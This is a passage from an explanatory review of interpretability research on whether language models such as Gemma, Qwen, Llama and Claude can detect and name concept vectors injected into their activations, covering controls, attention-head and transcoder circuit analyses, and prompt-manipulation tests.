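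The labels were digits, letters or number words, in their usual order or shuffled. Shuffling tests whether the model relies on each position in the list having a fixed label, such as "3" for the fourth word when numbering starts at 0. The table averages the results over the three kinds of label.

| Model | Right position, ordered labels | Right position, shuffled labels | "None" on controls, ordered labels | "None" on controls, shuffled labels |
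|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59% | 50% | 93% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 31% | 87% | 39% |
| Gemma3-12B | 79% | 53% | 97% | 79% |

Even with shuffled labels, all three models named the correct position well above the 10% of the time expected from guessing. But Llama also named a position on 61% of control trials with shuffled labels, so its reports were poor evidence that an injection had occurred. The control figures are rough because each kind of label had only 30 control prompts.

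Two further controls tested simpler explanations. In one, Zou and colleagues replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length. With ordered digits as labels, accuracy fell from 84% to 0% for Gemma, from 48% to 0.8% for Qwen and from 72% to 6.7% for Llama. The random vectors didn't make the models report a position more often than on control trials, so a large disturbance alone doesn't explain the original results. In the other control, they replaced one of the listed words with the name of the concept, without injecting anything. The models picked out the new word on at most 11% of trials, and using a random word instead gave similar results, so an out-of-place word in the text doesn't explain the original results either.

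Zou and colleagues take the random-vector result as evidence against a general anomaly detector. However, the comparison favours the concept vectors, because the researchers selected the concepts, but not the random vectors, for success. The word control also disturbs the model much less than injection does, since the injected vectors were three to six times as long as the activations they altered. But the random vectors were as long as the concept vectors and produced no extra reports, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any strong injection biases the model towards yes.

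### Separate parts for whether and where

Zou and colleagues copied the outputs of selected attention heads from one run into another to find out how the models produce these answers. They found that a set of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affects whether the model reports a position at all, and that one or two "router heads" in a later layer help determine which position it reports.

When the researchers replaced the gate heads' outputs in an injected run with those from a control run, Gemma's rate of "none" answers rose from 24% to 81%. When they did the reverse, its rate of position reports in the control run rose from 12% to 63%. The other two models changed in the same directions.

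They then combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with the injection at one word with the router heads' outputs from a run with the injection at another. The models named the router heads' word on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word on only 3% to 5%. Location information alone was usually not enough to produce a report. With the router heads' outputs from an injected run and the gate heads' outputs from a control run, all three models answered "none" on more than half of the trials.

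This division helps show which part of the task a bias could explain. The gate heads might only make the model more likely to report something, as a yes-bias would, although random vectors did not trigger such reports. A bias could not explain the role of the router heads, which must carry information about where the injection was. When the researchers forced the router heads to attend to the token after a different word, that word became the most frequent answer in all three models on average, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

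The gate heads also help to explain why the models locate some concepts better than others. An attention head's score for an earlier position is given by

score = (key · query) / √n

Here n is the number of entries in the key. An injection changes the key, and the direction of the change relative to the query matters more than its size. If the query is (2, 0), a change of (3, 1) in the key adds 6 to the product, while a change of (1, 3), which has the same length, adds only 2. For well-located concepts, the main change in the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as for poorly located ones, but the queries responded to its direction 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. Whether a model reports an injection therefore seems to depend more on how its heads respond to the change than on the size of the change. The study used models of at most 12 billion parameters, with one injection layer and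 strength for each, so other mechanisms may matter in larger models or free-form answers.

### Testing for a single "yes" direction

A more specific version of the yes-bias objection is that one direction in activation space promotes "yes", and the model reports the concepts whose vectors happen to point that way. This could explain why a model detects some concepts and misses others. Macar and colleagues tested this in Gemma3-27B. They divided their 500 concepts into 242 that the model detected on at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often. They then took the direction from the mean vector of the less-detected group to the mean vector of the more-detected group.

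Any concept vector is the sum of a part along this direction and a remainder at right angles to it. Suppose each vector had two numbers, the first for the part along the direction and the second for the remainder. If a detected concept is (5, 2) and a missed one is (1, 4), swapping their first numbers turns the detected vector into (1, 2), and swapping their second numbers instead turns it into (5, 4). If the direction alone decided detection, the model would miss the concept after the first swap and still detect it after the second.

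| Concepts | Detection rate before swapping | After swapping the part along the direction | After swapping the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Usually missed | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Each swap closed roughly 40% to 50% of the gap between the two groups, so the direction and the remainder matter about equally. Mixing parts of two vectors might produce an unnatural combination that is harder to detect. That could explain some of the drop for the detected concepts, but not why both swaps made the missed concepts easier to detect.

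Macar and colleagues repeated the swaps with the direction that best predicted detection rates, in case they had first chosen the wrong one. For concepts the model usually detected, swapping the part along this direction lowered detection from 65.3% to 49.6%, while swapping the rest lowered it to 31.6%. They also looked for components in later layers that push the output towards "Yes". Removing the 200 strongest had no meaningful effect on detection, and copying their activity into runs without an injection produced almost no reports. The components that mattered pushed the output towards "No" and became less active after an injection.

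Their other test uses pairs of opposite vectors. If A and B are two concept vectors, then A − B and B − A point in opposite directions. For any fixed "yes" direction u,

u · (A − B) = −u · (B − A)

If one of these vectors pushes the model towards "yes", the other must push it away, so at most one of them should lead to detection. Yet the model detected both vectors in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of usually detected concepts, and in 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of usually missed concepts.

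The first figure is incompatible with a single "yes" direction, but it doesn't exclude Godet's explanation, because a disturbance that unsettles a confident "no" could do so in either direction. Confusion would then have to explain why this happened seven times as often with the detected concepts. Macar and colleagues also ruled out the length of the vectors as an explanation for which concepts Gemma detects, so any such confusion would have to depend on which directions the injection disturbs, not only on how strongly.

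## Noticing an injection without knowing its content

A model that correctly answers "yes" after an injection must also say what the injected thought is about, and it may name the right concept, a wrong one or none. Lindsey's scoring counts the "yes" only if the model also names the right concept. In March 2026, Lederman and Mahowald argued that this conflates detecting an injection with identifying its content, which depend on different processes. In their view, a model can notice an injection without having access to its content. They call such introspection "content-agnostic".

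### Why naming needs less explanation

In its last step, a language model multiplies the final activation by a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary, which gives that token's logit. Let h be the activation, u the fixed vector for "bread" and v the concept vector. An injection just before this step changes the logit of "bread" from u · h to

u · (h + αv) = u · h + α(u · v)

If u is (1, 0, 1) and v is the invented "bread" vector from earlier, (2, 0, 1), then u · v is 3. A strength of 2 therefore adds 6 to the logit of "bread", which multiplies its odds by about 400 against any word whose logit stays the same. Real injections are made in earlier layers, and the remaining layers transform them, but the same principle applies. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* points out that it is unsurprising for a model to output "bread" when someone adds a "bread" direction in a late layer. Adding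 that direction does not raise the logit of "yes" in the same direct way.

Two results suggest that noticing an injection and naming its concept are at least partly separate processes. Macar and colleagues found only a moderate rank correlation (0.37) between how strongly a vector promotes its own word and how easily the model detects it, across the 419 of their 500 concepts whose names are single tokens. They also rotated the vectors of usually missed concepts towards the nearest word vectors, which should have made those concepts easier to say, but detection did not improve.

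### Detecting 821 concepts

Lederman and Mahowald tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B on Lindsey's 50 words and 771 other common nouns, chosen to vary in concreteness and frequency. They used injection strengths of 3.5 to 6 in Qwen and 7 to 10 in Llama.

When an answer claimed to detect something, a judge model classified the answer's identification of the concept as correct, wrong or vague, where "vague" meant that it named no particular concept. The criterion for "correct" was generous and included related concepts, such as "hamburger" for "food" and "cold" for "snow". A wrong answer therefore named a concept with no evident connection to the injected one, such as "apple" for "algorithms".

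Llama needed strong injections, detecting fewer than 25% at strengths of 3 to 6 even at the best layer. At the higher strengths, it detected the injection in 32% of coherent answers at layer 30 and named the concept in 13%, so in roughly 19% it reported an injection without getting the concept right. At a strength of 11, its answers to late-layer injections were almost all incoherent. Qwen detected 30% to 60% of injections at strengths of 5 and 6 in its more responsive layers. The concepts it detected most often included "effect", "statement" and "situation", which are very different from the "garlic" and "chocolate" that Gemma3-27B noticed.

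Some of these reports may not be detections. Lederman and Mahowald kept the wording of the experiment but asked Qwen whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen always said "no" without an injection, but with an injection at layer 30 it said "yes" on up to 12% to 16% of trials. A push towards "yes" of that size cannot explain most of the reports, but it would produce the kind of answer discussed here, a "yes" followed by an unrelated name.

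### Apples and elephants

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it usually said "apple". For injections at layers 20 to 35 with strengths of 5 to 6, "apple" made up more than 85% of its wrong guesses. If these guesses reflected partial information about the injected concept, they should have varied with it.

To find out where the word "apple" came from, Lederman and Mahowald gave both models 80 prompts with no injection and measured the probability that the answer would begin with that word.

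| Prompt | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Name a fruit. | Over 99.8% | 1.6% |
| Name a word. | 96.9% | 0.01% |
| Say a word, any word. | 68.0% | Under 0.01% |
| Name a noun, any noun. | 35.2% | Under 0.01% |
| Pick a random word. | 2.4% | Under 0.01% |

"Apple" seems to be Qwen's default answer when it has to produce a word and has no information about which one to choose. This explanation fits Llama less well, because Llama hardly ever began with "apple" on these prompts, yet "apple" was also its most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the injection itself may somehow make the word more likely.

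One of their control questions also supports this. They injected ten concepts, none of them a fruit, while asking Qwen "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" Qwen answered "no" without an injection but "yes" on 22.7% of injected trials. For the other questions it normally answered "no", the rate of "yes" answers stayed below 3%. The disturbance may therefore push Qwen directly towards fruit, as well as leaving it without a better guess.

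The helpful-only Opus 4 also favoured "apple" and "elephant" in its false reports, and Gemma reported apples on "Trial 30", so apples appear in reports by models from four companies. Opus 4.1's answers for random and reversed vectors fit the pattern less well, since "Pennsylvania" and "awareness" are not typical examples of a noun.

### Right names come later than wrong ones

Lederman and Mahowald also counted how many words Qwen wrote before it named a concept. "Apple" and other wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words. Correct names appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20, and after about 43 when it was at layer 35. They then had a judge model read 2,915 answers piece by piece and record when each one had made clear whether Qwen was reporting an injection and which concept it was naming. Many answers reported or denied an injection with their first word. Wrong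 names came later, and correct names came last.

Detection came before naming, but this means little because the prompt asks the two questions in that order. It is more informative that right names came later than wrong ones. If the model learned the content when it noticed the injection, it should take no longer to give a right name than a wrong one. Lederman and Mahowald think the model says "apple" by default unless the continuing injection pushes it towards another word first. At layer 20, however, the delay was only about three words.

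They tested this explanation by stopping the injection at the end of the prompt, so that nothing pushed Qwen towards the concept while it wrote. Qwen still detected the injection about as often as before. For injections at layers 50 to 90, however, the right word appeared much less often, so most of the correct naming at those layers depended on the injection continuing while Qwen wrote.

For injections at layers 20 to 40, though, stopping the injection early didn't significantly change how often the right word appeared. Whatever led Qwen to the right word in those cases must have reached the answer through the cache. So these experiments are good evidence that a model can notice an injection without knowing its content, but they don't show that the content is never available.

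### Different layers for noticing and naming

A low naming rate does not by itself imply that detection and naming rely on two processes. Answering yes or no takes at most one bit of information, while identifying one of 821 equally likely concepts takes about 9.7 bits (log₂ 821). A single weak signal could be enough to detect an injection but not to name the concept, just as someone may hear a voice in the next room without making out the words.

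Macar and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way. They injected their 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B at different layers and measured detection and forced identification separately. The model detected injections most often when they were in the middle layers, but forced identification kept improving towards the late layers. If both depended on the strength of a single signal, moving the injection should have changed them in the same direction. The difference would be explained if detection needs several layers of processing after the injection, while identification mainly needs the injection to be close to the output.

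Detecting an injection and naming its concept are partly related abilities. Gemma was better at naming the concepts it detected more often, but only when they were injected at the middle layers or later. Macar and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms are mostly separate and may overlap at some layers.

Interventions on the model's components support this. When the researchers reset the 200 components that most strongly promote "No" to their activity on control trials, Gemma's detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, while its forced identification rate fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Gemma could still name many concepts whose injection it no longer reported. Qwen does the reverse when it reports an injection but says "apple".

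### A comparison with human introspection

Lederman and Mahowald argue that a content-agnostic mechanism is consistent with leading theories of introspection in philosophy and psychology. They compare the models' guesses to the way people explain their own behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson held that people often infer a plausible cause for their behaviour and mistake the inference for observation. In one of their studies, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. On this comparison, a model detects that something has happened and then supplies a typical example of a thought, such as a thought about an apple.

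The comparison fits Qwen's invented names better than its detection of the injection. Nisbett and Wilson denied that people observe the causes of their judgements, but accepted that people know much about the contents of their minds, such as what they are attending to. Qwen fails in nearly the opposite way, reporting that a thought is present but getting its content wrong. A closer human parallel may be the sense of having forgotten something without knowing what.

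Lederman and Mahowald also mention the higher-order thought theory of consciousness, associated with the philosopher David Rosenthal, under which introspective access may be enough for conscious experience. They take no position on whether their results involve the right kind of access. They may not, because the theory requires a thought about being in a particular state, and a mechanism that detects only that something is unusual may not produce such a thought.

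### When the content does get through

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 could not have reached their 20% success rate by guessing "apple" by default, because "apple" was never the injected concept. But Lindsey kept injecting the concept while the models wrote their answers, so the continued injection may have made them name it, rather than whatever made them say "yes" when asked if they noticed an injection.

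The list test in *Latent Introspection* avoids this problem because the vector was removed before the model was asked the question. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's choices still depended on the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the result shows only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model's introspective mechanism can use them.

Another approach is to measure how often the injection alone makes a model name the concept. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave six models the same injections with a prompt that did not mention injected thoughts and asked for the first word that came to mind. Gemma3-27B gave the injected concept in 3.3% of these trials, compared with 31.3% when the prompt asked about injected thoughts. The injection's direct effect on word choice therefore explains little of how often Gemma named the concept, although the two prompts differ in other ways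 that could affect which word it chooses.

Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model that also processes images, shows the opposite pattern. It reported 61% of concept injections, 9% of random vectors of the same relative strength and none of the controls, so it was clearly responding to something about the concept vectors. But it named the right concept on only 3.3% of trials, compared with 8.7% when it was asked for whatever word came to mind. Lederman and Mahowald's account fits this model well but does not fit Gemma.

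Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also found a way to make Gemma say "yes" more often. They took the difference between its activations on injected trials where it leaned towards "yes" and those where it leaned towards "no", and added it at layer 45. With nothing injected, this produced false reports on 83% of trials under their standard prompt, in which Gemma claimed to notice thoughts such as "apple" and "happiness". Gemma had denied every injection under a different prompt, which asked whether there was an injection before asking anything else. Adding the same difference made it report 80% of them and correctly identify the concept on 38.7% of trials. The difference was the same whatever concept was injected, so it could not have supplied the right names. Gemma therefore already had the information it needed to name those concepts when it denied the injections.

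## The circuit that turns an injection into a yes

To answer the detection question correctly, a model has to compare its activations with what would be normal in that context and answer differently if they don't match. Injecting a vector for "bread" changes much of what the later layers compute, but that alone doesn't explain why the model says "yes".

Lindsey conjectured in 2025 that models have an anomaly detector, which may be sensitive only to certain directions. This left him with a puzzle, because models never encounter injections in training, so the detector must have developed for some other purpose.

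In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues found that an injection leads Gemma3-27B to answer "yes" mainly by weakening its default "no".

### Reading what a layer computes

Each layer of Gemma has attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP processes the vector at each token position separately. It contains thousands of simple units called neurons, many of which are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things.

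Researchers get around this with a transcoder, a second network that they train to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. It has many more units than the MLP, but only a few are active at a time, so each tends to respond to something recognisable. Researchers call these units features. A feature's activity is roughly

a = max(0, e · h + b)

Here h is the MLP's input, e is the direction the feature responds to, and b is a constant. The feature adds a × d to the output, where d is its output direction. Google DeepMind has published transcoders for Gemma 3, and the ones used here have about 262,000 features per layer. To label a feature, Macar and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the 20 text passages that most activate the feature and had it describe what they have in common.

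Researchers can also change one feature at a time. Suppose a feature's activity is 5 after an injection and 2 on control trials. Adding −3 × d to the MLP's output resets the feature to its control value and leaves the rest of the output unchanged, including whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Zou and colleagues object that a transcoder is a separately trained approximation, so its features may not match the model's own computation.

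### Which layer matters

Macar and colleagues first tested whole components, which doesn't require a transcoder. They injected concepts at layer 37, replaced the output of one later attention layer or MLP with its average output on control trials, and measured how often Gemma still reported an injection. Replacing any single attention layer made little difference. Replacing the MLP in layer 45 lowered the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any component. This MLP was also the only component that significantly raised detection when they copied its output from a run with an injection into one without.

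Layer 45 also stood out when the concept was injected at layer 29, so its importance doesn't come from being a fixed number of layers after the injection.

Differences between the experiments may explain why Macar and colleagues found only a small effect of attention, while Zou and colleagues found that 32 attention heads control whether smaller models report an injection. Zou and colleagues injected at one earlier token, so attention had to carry the information to the end of the prompt. Macar and colleagues injected at every token from just before "Trial 1", so the last token already carried the vector. Macar and colleagues also replaced one attention layer at a time, and other layers may have compensated. Their later analysis found that attention in layers 39 and 61 contributes to the answer, but they acknowledge that its role remains unclear.

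### The features behind the default "no"

To find out what layer 45 and the layers after it contribute, Macar and colleagues scored each feature by how strongly it pushes the answer towards "Yes" or "No":

score = a × (d · u)

Here u is the direction that raises the logit of "Yes" relative to "No". They selected the 200 features that push hardest towards "No", which are those with the most negative scores, and called them gates. The gates lie in layers 45 to 61.

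The top-ranked gate is in layer 45. In ordinary text, it is most active just before an emphatic "no", for example when somebody can't say no to an offer or when "No" is the answer in a list of customer questions. With the prompt about injected thoughts, it is most active when nothing has been injected. Its activity falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers inject the vector or its reverse. A plot of its activity against injection strength, with reversed injections on the left, forms an upside-down V.

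The name "gate" can be confusing because Zou and colleagues use it for heads whose outputs promote a report after an injection, while Gemma's gate features block a report until an injection weakens them.

Macar and colleagues tested the gates in both directions, using 100 randomly chosen concepts. They ran the same tests on the "evidence carriers", a much larger group of features in earlier layers that help weaken the gates.

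| What the researchers changed | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Set up to 200 gates back to their control values during an injection | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Copied the gates' injected values into runs without an injection | 0% | At most 25.1% |
| Set 441,000 evidence carriers back to their control values during an injection | 38.6% | 13.8% |
| Copied the carriers' injected values into runs without an injection | 0% | About 10.5% |

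Restoring the gates removed about three quarters of the detections. This is partly expected, because the researchers chose features that push towards "No", and restoring them should make "No" more likely. But the result also shows that injections weaken these features and that most detections depend on that weakening. The features that push hardest towards "Yes" had no comparable effect, so injections seem to produce a "Yes" mainly by removing support for "No".

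The second row shows that weakening the gates can be enough to produce a report. Gemma reported an injected thought on up to a quarter of these trials, even though they involved no injection. This is still well below the 39.5% for real injections, so the gates cannot be the whole mechanism.

The gap may be partly because the researchers changed the features only at the last token of the prompt. Gemma often doesn't answer straight away. After an injection of "chocolate", for example, it began with "Oh... oh wow. Okay." before it said yes. An actual injection continues through these words and can keep affecting the answer, while the copied gate values directly affect only the computation before the first word. The transcoder may also have missed part of what the MLPs do.

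### How many weak signals lower a gate

A gate that responds to injections in both directions must depend on earlier features. If we ignore other processing along the way, e · h changes linearly with the injection strength α. A single feature's activity can then rise or fall as α increases, but it can't peak at an intermediate value.

Two earlier features can solve this problem if one responds to the concept vector and the other to its reverse, and both lower the gate. In an invented example, let their activities be c₁ = max(0, α) and c₂ = max(0, −α), and let the gate's activity be

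g = max(0, 10 − 2c₁ − 2c₂)

| Injection strength α | One feature alone, max(0, 10 − 2α) | Gate with two earlier features |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 16 | 4 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

This arrangement would explain why Gemma sometimes detects both a vector and its opposite. If Claude has a similar circuit, it could also explain why Opus 4.1 noticed reversed concept vectors about as well as the originals. The arrangement resembles Lindsey's idea of a neuron for each monitored direction, except that the detection is spread over several layers.

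Macar and colleagues therefore searched for evidence carriers, which are features that become steadily more active as the injection gets stronger and whose output lowers the gates' activity. Most are in the layers soon after the injection, with the largest number in layer 38. Some respond to particular subjects. For example, a feature for geological terms is active after an injection of "granite", and one for astronomy is active after "constellations". Others, such as features for interjections and informal transitions, respond to many different concepts.

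To test whether the carriers lower the top-ranked gate, the researchers reset them to their control values during an injection. The gate's activity roughly doubled, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950, depending on the concept. Resetting only the most important 5% of the carriers raised it substantially, while resetting features with little calculated influence on the gate had almost no effect. The carriers lowered the gate both for "trees", which Gemma detects on 97% of trials, and for "monuments", which it never detects. The gate stays more active for concepts Gemma tends to miss, so Macar and colleagues suggest that Gemma misses a concept when the carriers don't lower the gates far enough.

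However, that gate's activity correlates only weakly with detection (−0.23) and accounts for about 5% of the variation. Other gates also matter, and different carriers act on different gates. This may be why a small group of carriers can have a large effect on one gate but little effect on the answer.

No small set of carriers is necessary for detection, partly because an injected concept activates many carriers at once and each adds only a little to the total. If researchers reset a few thousand of them, the rest still lower the gates' activation. Resetting all 441,000 carriers, about 7% of the features in the layers after the injection, had a smaller effect than resetting fewer than 200 gates.

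The number of carriers is less meaningful than it looks, because a feature qualified if its correlations with detection and with correct naming merely differed from zero, and many features could meet that condition by chance. Resetting so many features may also undo much of the injection. When these features were reset, Gemma's ability to name the concept after a prefilled "yes" fell from 57.7% to 38.3%, so the carriers contain information about the concept as well as evidence that something is unusual.

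### Following "bread" through the circuit

Gemma detects "bread" on 91% of trials. Macar and colleagues traced this concept by calculating how much each feature contributes to the effect of the injection on the answer. If A is a feature's activity, α is the injection strength and y is the score of the answer, the contribution at a given strength is

contribution = (change in A per unit of α) × (change in y per unit of A)

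If a feature's activity rises by 3 for each unit of injection strength, and each unit of activity moves the answer by 0.5, the feature contributes 1.5 per unit of strength. A feature that reacts strongly to bread but doesn't affect the answer contributes nothing. Because both rates change as the injection gets stronger, the researchers added up the contributions over small steps from a strength of 0 to 6.1.

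The path begins at layer 37, where the researchers add the "bread" vector to the residual stream. The vector activates a feature that responds to food preferences and descriptions of meals, as well as features with no particular connection to bread. Both kinds feed into evidence carriers in the following layers. One of the main carriers for another gate in layer 45 is a feature in layer 41 that responds to interjections and informal transitions. This feature is also among the main carriers when the injected concept is "trees", "monuments" or "constellations". By this stage, part of the signal no longer depends on which concept the researchers injected.

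The paths from these carriers converge on the top-ranked gate in layer 45. Without an injection, this gate would be highly active and support "No". The carriers lower its activity and other gates are also weakened, so Gemma can answer "yes". It then names bread through largely separate processing in later layers.

The path changes when the researchers also add the bias vector trained to improve detection. The gate in layer 45 then contributes much less, and features in layers 58 to 61 contribute more. One path still starts at the food feature, but it runs through features for conditional grammar and answer boundaries to a feature in layer 60 that is active before affirmative replies. The bias vector therefore seems to bypass the gate, at least partly, so the large improvement it produces is weak evidence of how the circuit works without it.

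### Why training would produce such a circuit

Post-training seems to create the gates, or at least to strengthen them considerably. The upside-down V is prominent in the finished Gemma model but much weaker in its base model, where replacing the MLP in layer 45 also has no special effect. Neither result is conclusive. The researchers analysed the base model with a transcoder that Google DeepMind had trained on the finished model, so it may fit the base model poorly. The base model also doesn't distinguish injected trials from controls, so replacing the MLP can't disrupt successful detection. Still, both results fit the earlier finding that a "yes" first becomes informative with preference training.

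The gates don't seem to be part of the refusal mechanism. Weakening refusal makes Gemma report more injections, but the upside-down V and the importance of layer 45 both remained. A commenter on the LessWrong summary of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* nonetheless points out a resemblance to a refusal circuit in Qwen3-8B, where one attention head is inactive by default and becomes active when a request is harmful. The commenter suggests that preference training may add a small control circuit to representations the model already has, both for refusals and for reports of injections.

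This would solve part of Lindsey's puzzle. A default "no" is useful for ordinary questions, since an assistant should often deny things it has no evidence for. Training could strengthen that default without any injections. This doesn't explain why so many features can weaken it.

Macar and colleagues suggest that Gemma detects injections by reusing a mechanism for recognising factual content. The direction that best separates the average detected concept from the average missed one also separates text about code, science and concrete objects from text about abstract concepts, self-corrections and the nature of language models. When the researchers added this direction while Gemma answered other questions, its answers sounded more assertive and enthusiastic but no more surprised. They then computed the same kind of direction from activations in layer 45, after seven layers had processed the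 injection. Adding this second direction made the answers sound more assertive and considerably more surprised.

This is some evidence for Lindsey's conjecture, because the layers in between seem to add a signal of novelty that the concept vectors lack. The features after the injection also predict Gemma's detection rate for each concept better than the concept vectors do, accounting for 62% of the variation compared with 44%. But the circuit tests all use the prompt about injected thoughts, so they don't show whether the carriers adjust to the context, as Lindsey's anomaly detector would have to. A carrier that responds to food might lower the gates just as much in a conversation about baking.

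Models might also benefit from noticing when their own output goes off course. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested this by amplifying an irrelevant feature while a model wrote, such as one for culinary terms during an answer about organising closets. Some models began off topic and then corrected themselves. They seem to have noticed the problem mostly by reading their own text, so the experiment provides little evidence that models need an internal detector to notice it. When a model was given an off-topic beginning with its activations unaltered, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% when its activations were altered. Reading its recent text did not fully explain how the altered model then stayed on topic, so some internal process may help with that.

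### Does a released "no" count as introspection?

Nobody yet knows how common this circuit is. Macar and colleagues traced it only in versions of Gemma3-27B. In Qwen and OLMo, they measured the models' answers and did not identify the same features. In three model families, Zou and colleagues found that separate components control whether a model reports an injection, but they studied attention heads and did not determine what the MLPs do.

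Even a complete account of the circuit might not settle whether Gemma introspects. Singh and colleagues imagine a model in which an injection makes the activation vectors longer, and a feature that responds to long activations directly makes the model output "my activations were altered". The report would be reliable, but the feature might only pass on a signal. They compare it to the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the temperature changes. Saying that the strip "represents" temperature adds nothing to this description unless the rest of the system uses it to stand for temperature.

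Gemma's circuit is more complicated than this example. Many different directions can trigger it, and the length of the concept vectors doesn't explain which ones Gemma detects. But complexity alone doesn't answer the objection. The top-ranked gate responds to text that leads up to "no", which suggests that it concerns the answer to a question more than the model's state. If anything in the circuit represents an unusual internal state, it is more likely the combined activity of the carriers, but no one has shown that this activity represents such a state for the model.

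Zou and colleagues use a less demanding standard, arguing that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspective if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the state into words. Gemma's circuit seems to meet these conditions. The gates change the answer before the model has written anything, and a "bread" vector must pass through several stages before it can lead to "yes".

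The false reports that the researchers produced by copying gate values don't refute this view. Doctors can make a person see flashes of light by stimulating the brain, but that doesn't mean the person's ordinary vision isn't real. The false reports do show that Gemma has no reliable way to check what weakened its gates.

Singh and colleagues suggest looking for evidence that a model also uses such a signal for other purposes, such as judging how confident it should be. The nearest existing test found little sign of this. Adding the trained bias vector changed Gemma's accuracy at recognising false statements by between −3.0 and +0.9 percentage points across three kinds of text. When a hint changed its answer to a multiple-choice question, Gemma mentioned the hint in 21.5% of cases on one set of questions, compared with 37.5% without the vector. These results don't rule out a wider use for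 the original circuit, because the vector partly bypasses the gates, but they do show that a model can become much better at reporting injections without becoming better at reporting what influenced its answers.

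## Whether models sense the injection or only something unusual

The standard experiment has only two kinds of trial, injected trials and control trials without an injection. The statements "my activations were altered" and "something about my state is unusual" are both true on every injected trial and both false on every control trial. A model could get every trial right by tracking either one, so even a perfect detection rate wouldn't show which it had tracked.

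Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect the injection itself by adding a "gaslight" condition, in which the text alone pushes the model towards a concept and nothing is injected. A model that detects injections should report one on injected trials and deny one on gaslight trials, whereas a model that detects only that something is unusual should report an injection on both.

### Pushing a concept through the prompt

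The gaslight text is about twenty sentences long and comes before the usual explanation of the experiment. For "sushi", it tells the model that it can't stop thinking about sushi, that sushi is the key to happiness and that it must mention sushi in every response. The researchers used 32 concepts, including olives, Zurich and vagueness. On injected trials, they left this text out and added the concept vector at every token of the prompt's last line, "Trial 1: What do you detect?"

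In the two-way task, the prompt tells the model that half of the trials contain an injected thought. The model must begin its answer with 1 for no injection or 2 for an injection, and name the concept if it answers 2. It has no way to report that the text manipulated it. The table shows how often three of the models reported an injection.

| Model | Control trials | Injected trials | Gaslight trials |
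|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often after the gaslight text as after a real injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, also labelled gaslight trials as injections. Singh and colleagues add that if these scores measured introspection, Llama-3.1-70B would be substantially better at it than the Claude model Lindsey tested.

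The two-way result has a simpler possible explanation. The gaslight text includes an instruction to mention sushi, and the task calls for a concept only after the answer 2. A model that answers "2, sushi" may just be following instructions. Lindsey and others controlled for this kind of pretext on injected trials by giving the model another chance to mention the concept, but the two-way task doesn't.

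### Giving the model a third option

The three-way task removes this problem. The model is told that a third of the trials contain an injected thought, a third contain a prompt that manipulates it into talking about a certain word, and a third contain neither. It must name the concept in the first two cases, so an urge to mention sushi doesn't help it distinguish them.

No model reliably told injections apart from prompt manipulations. With the wording used for the main results, Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen3-32B was strongly biased toward answering that nothing had happened. Gemma3-27B failed as well. Llama-3.1-8B classified injected trials as injections 28.9% of the time and as prompt manipulations 30.0%. With a second wording, Qwen2.5-72B answered "control" on more than 90% of trials of every kind.

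Llama-3.1-70B did somewhat better with this second wording, which presents the task as a conversation.

| What the researchers did | Model answers "control" | Model answers "injection" | Model answers "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the gaslight text | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

If the three kinds of trial were equally common, the model would be right about 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It answered "injection" more than twice as often on injected trials as on gaslight trials, mostly because it noticed injections more often than the gaslight text. When it reported any manipulation, it chose "injection" 52% of the time after an injection and 38% after the gaslight text. So it had at most a weak ability to tell the causes apart. Its answers on injected trials also varied widely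 between concepts.

Where the vectors were injected may have made the task harder. Singh and colleagues searched for the layer and strength at which each model detected injections best. For Llama-3.1-70B, this was layer 2 of 80. The residual stream still largely reflects the input tokens that early in the model, so an injection there may resemble a change in the text more than Lindsey's injections did, about two thirds of the way through Claude. Singh and colleagues' vectors were also short, except in Gemma. Because activations tend to grow from layer to layer, the later injections in their search may have been too weak to be detected as well as the earlier ones.

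Not every oddity in a text makes a model report an injection. The models that Zou and colleagues tested rarely picked out an out-of-place word in a list. This is compatible with the result for twenty insistent sentences, because one stray word is a much milder oddity.

### Privileged access and second-order computation

Singh and colleagues argue that an experiment must meet two conditions to show introspection in a strong sense. Under the condition they call privileged access, the model's report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. Injection experiments meet this condition by design, because the text is the same on injected and control trials. (The researchers find that some other tests of introspection fail it, including one in which models predict labels computed from their own activations.)

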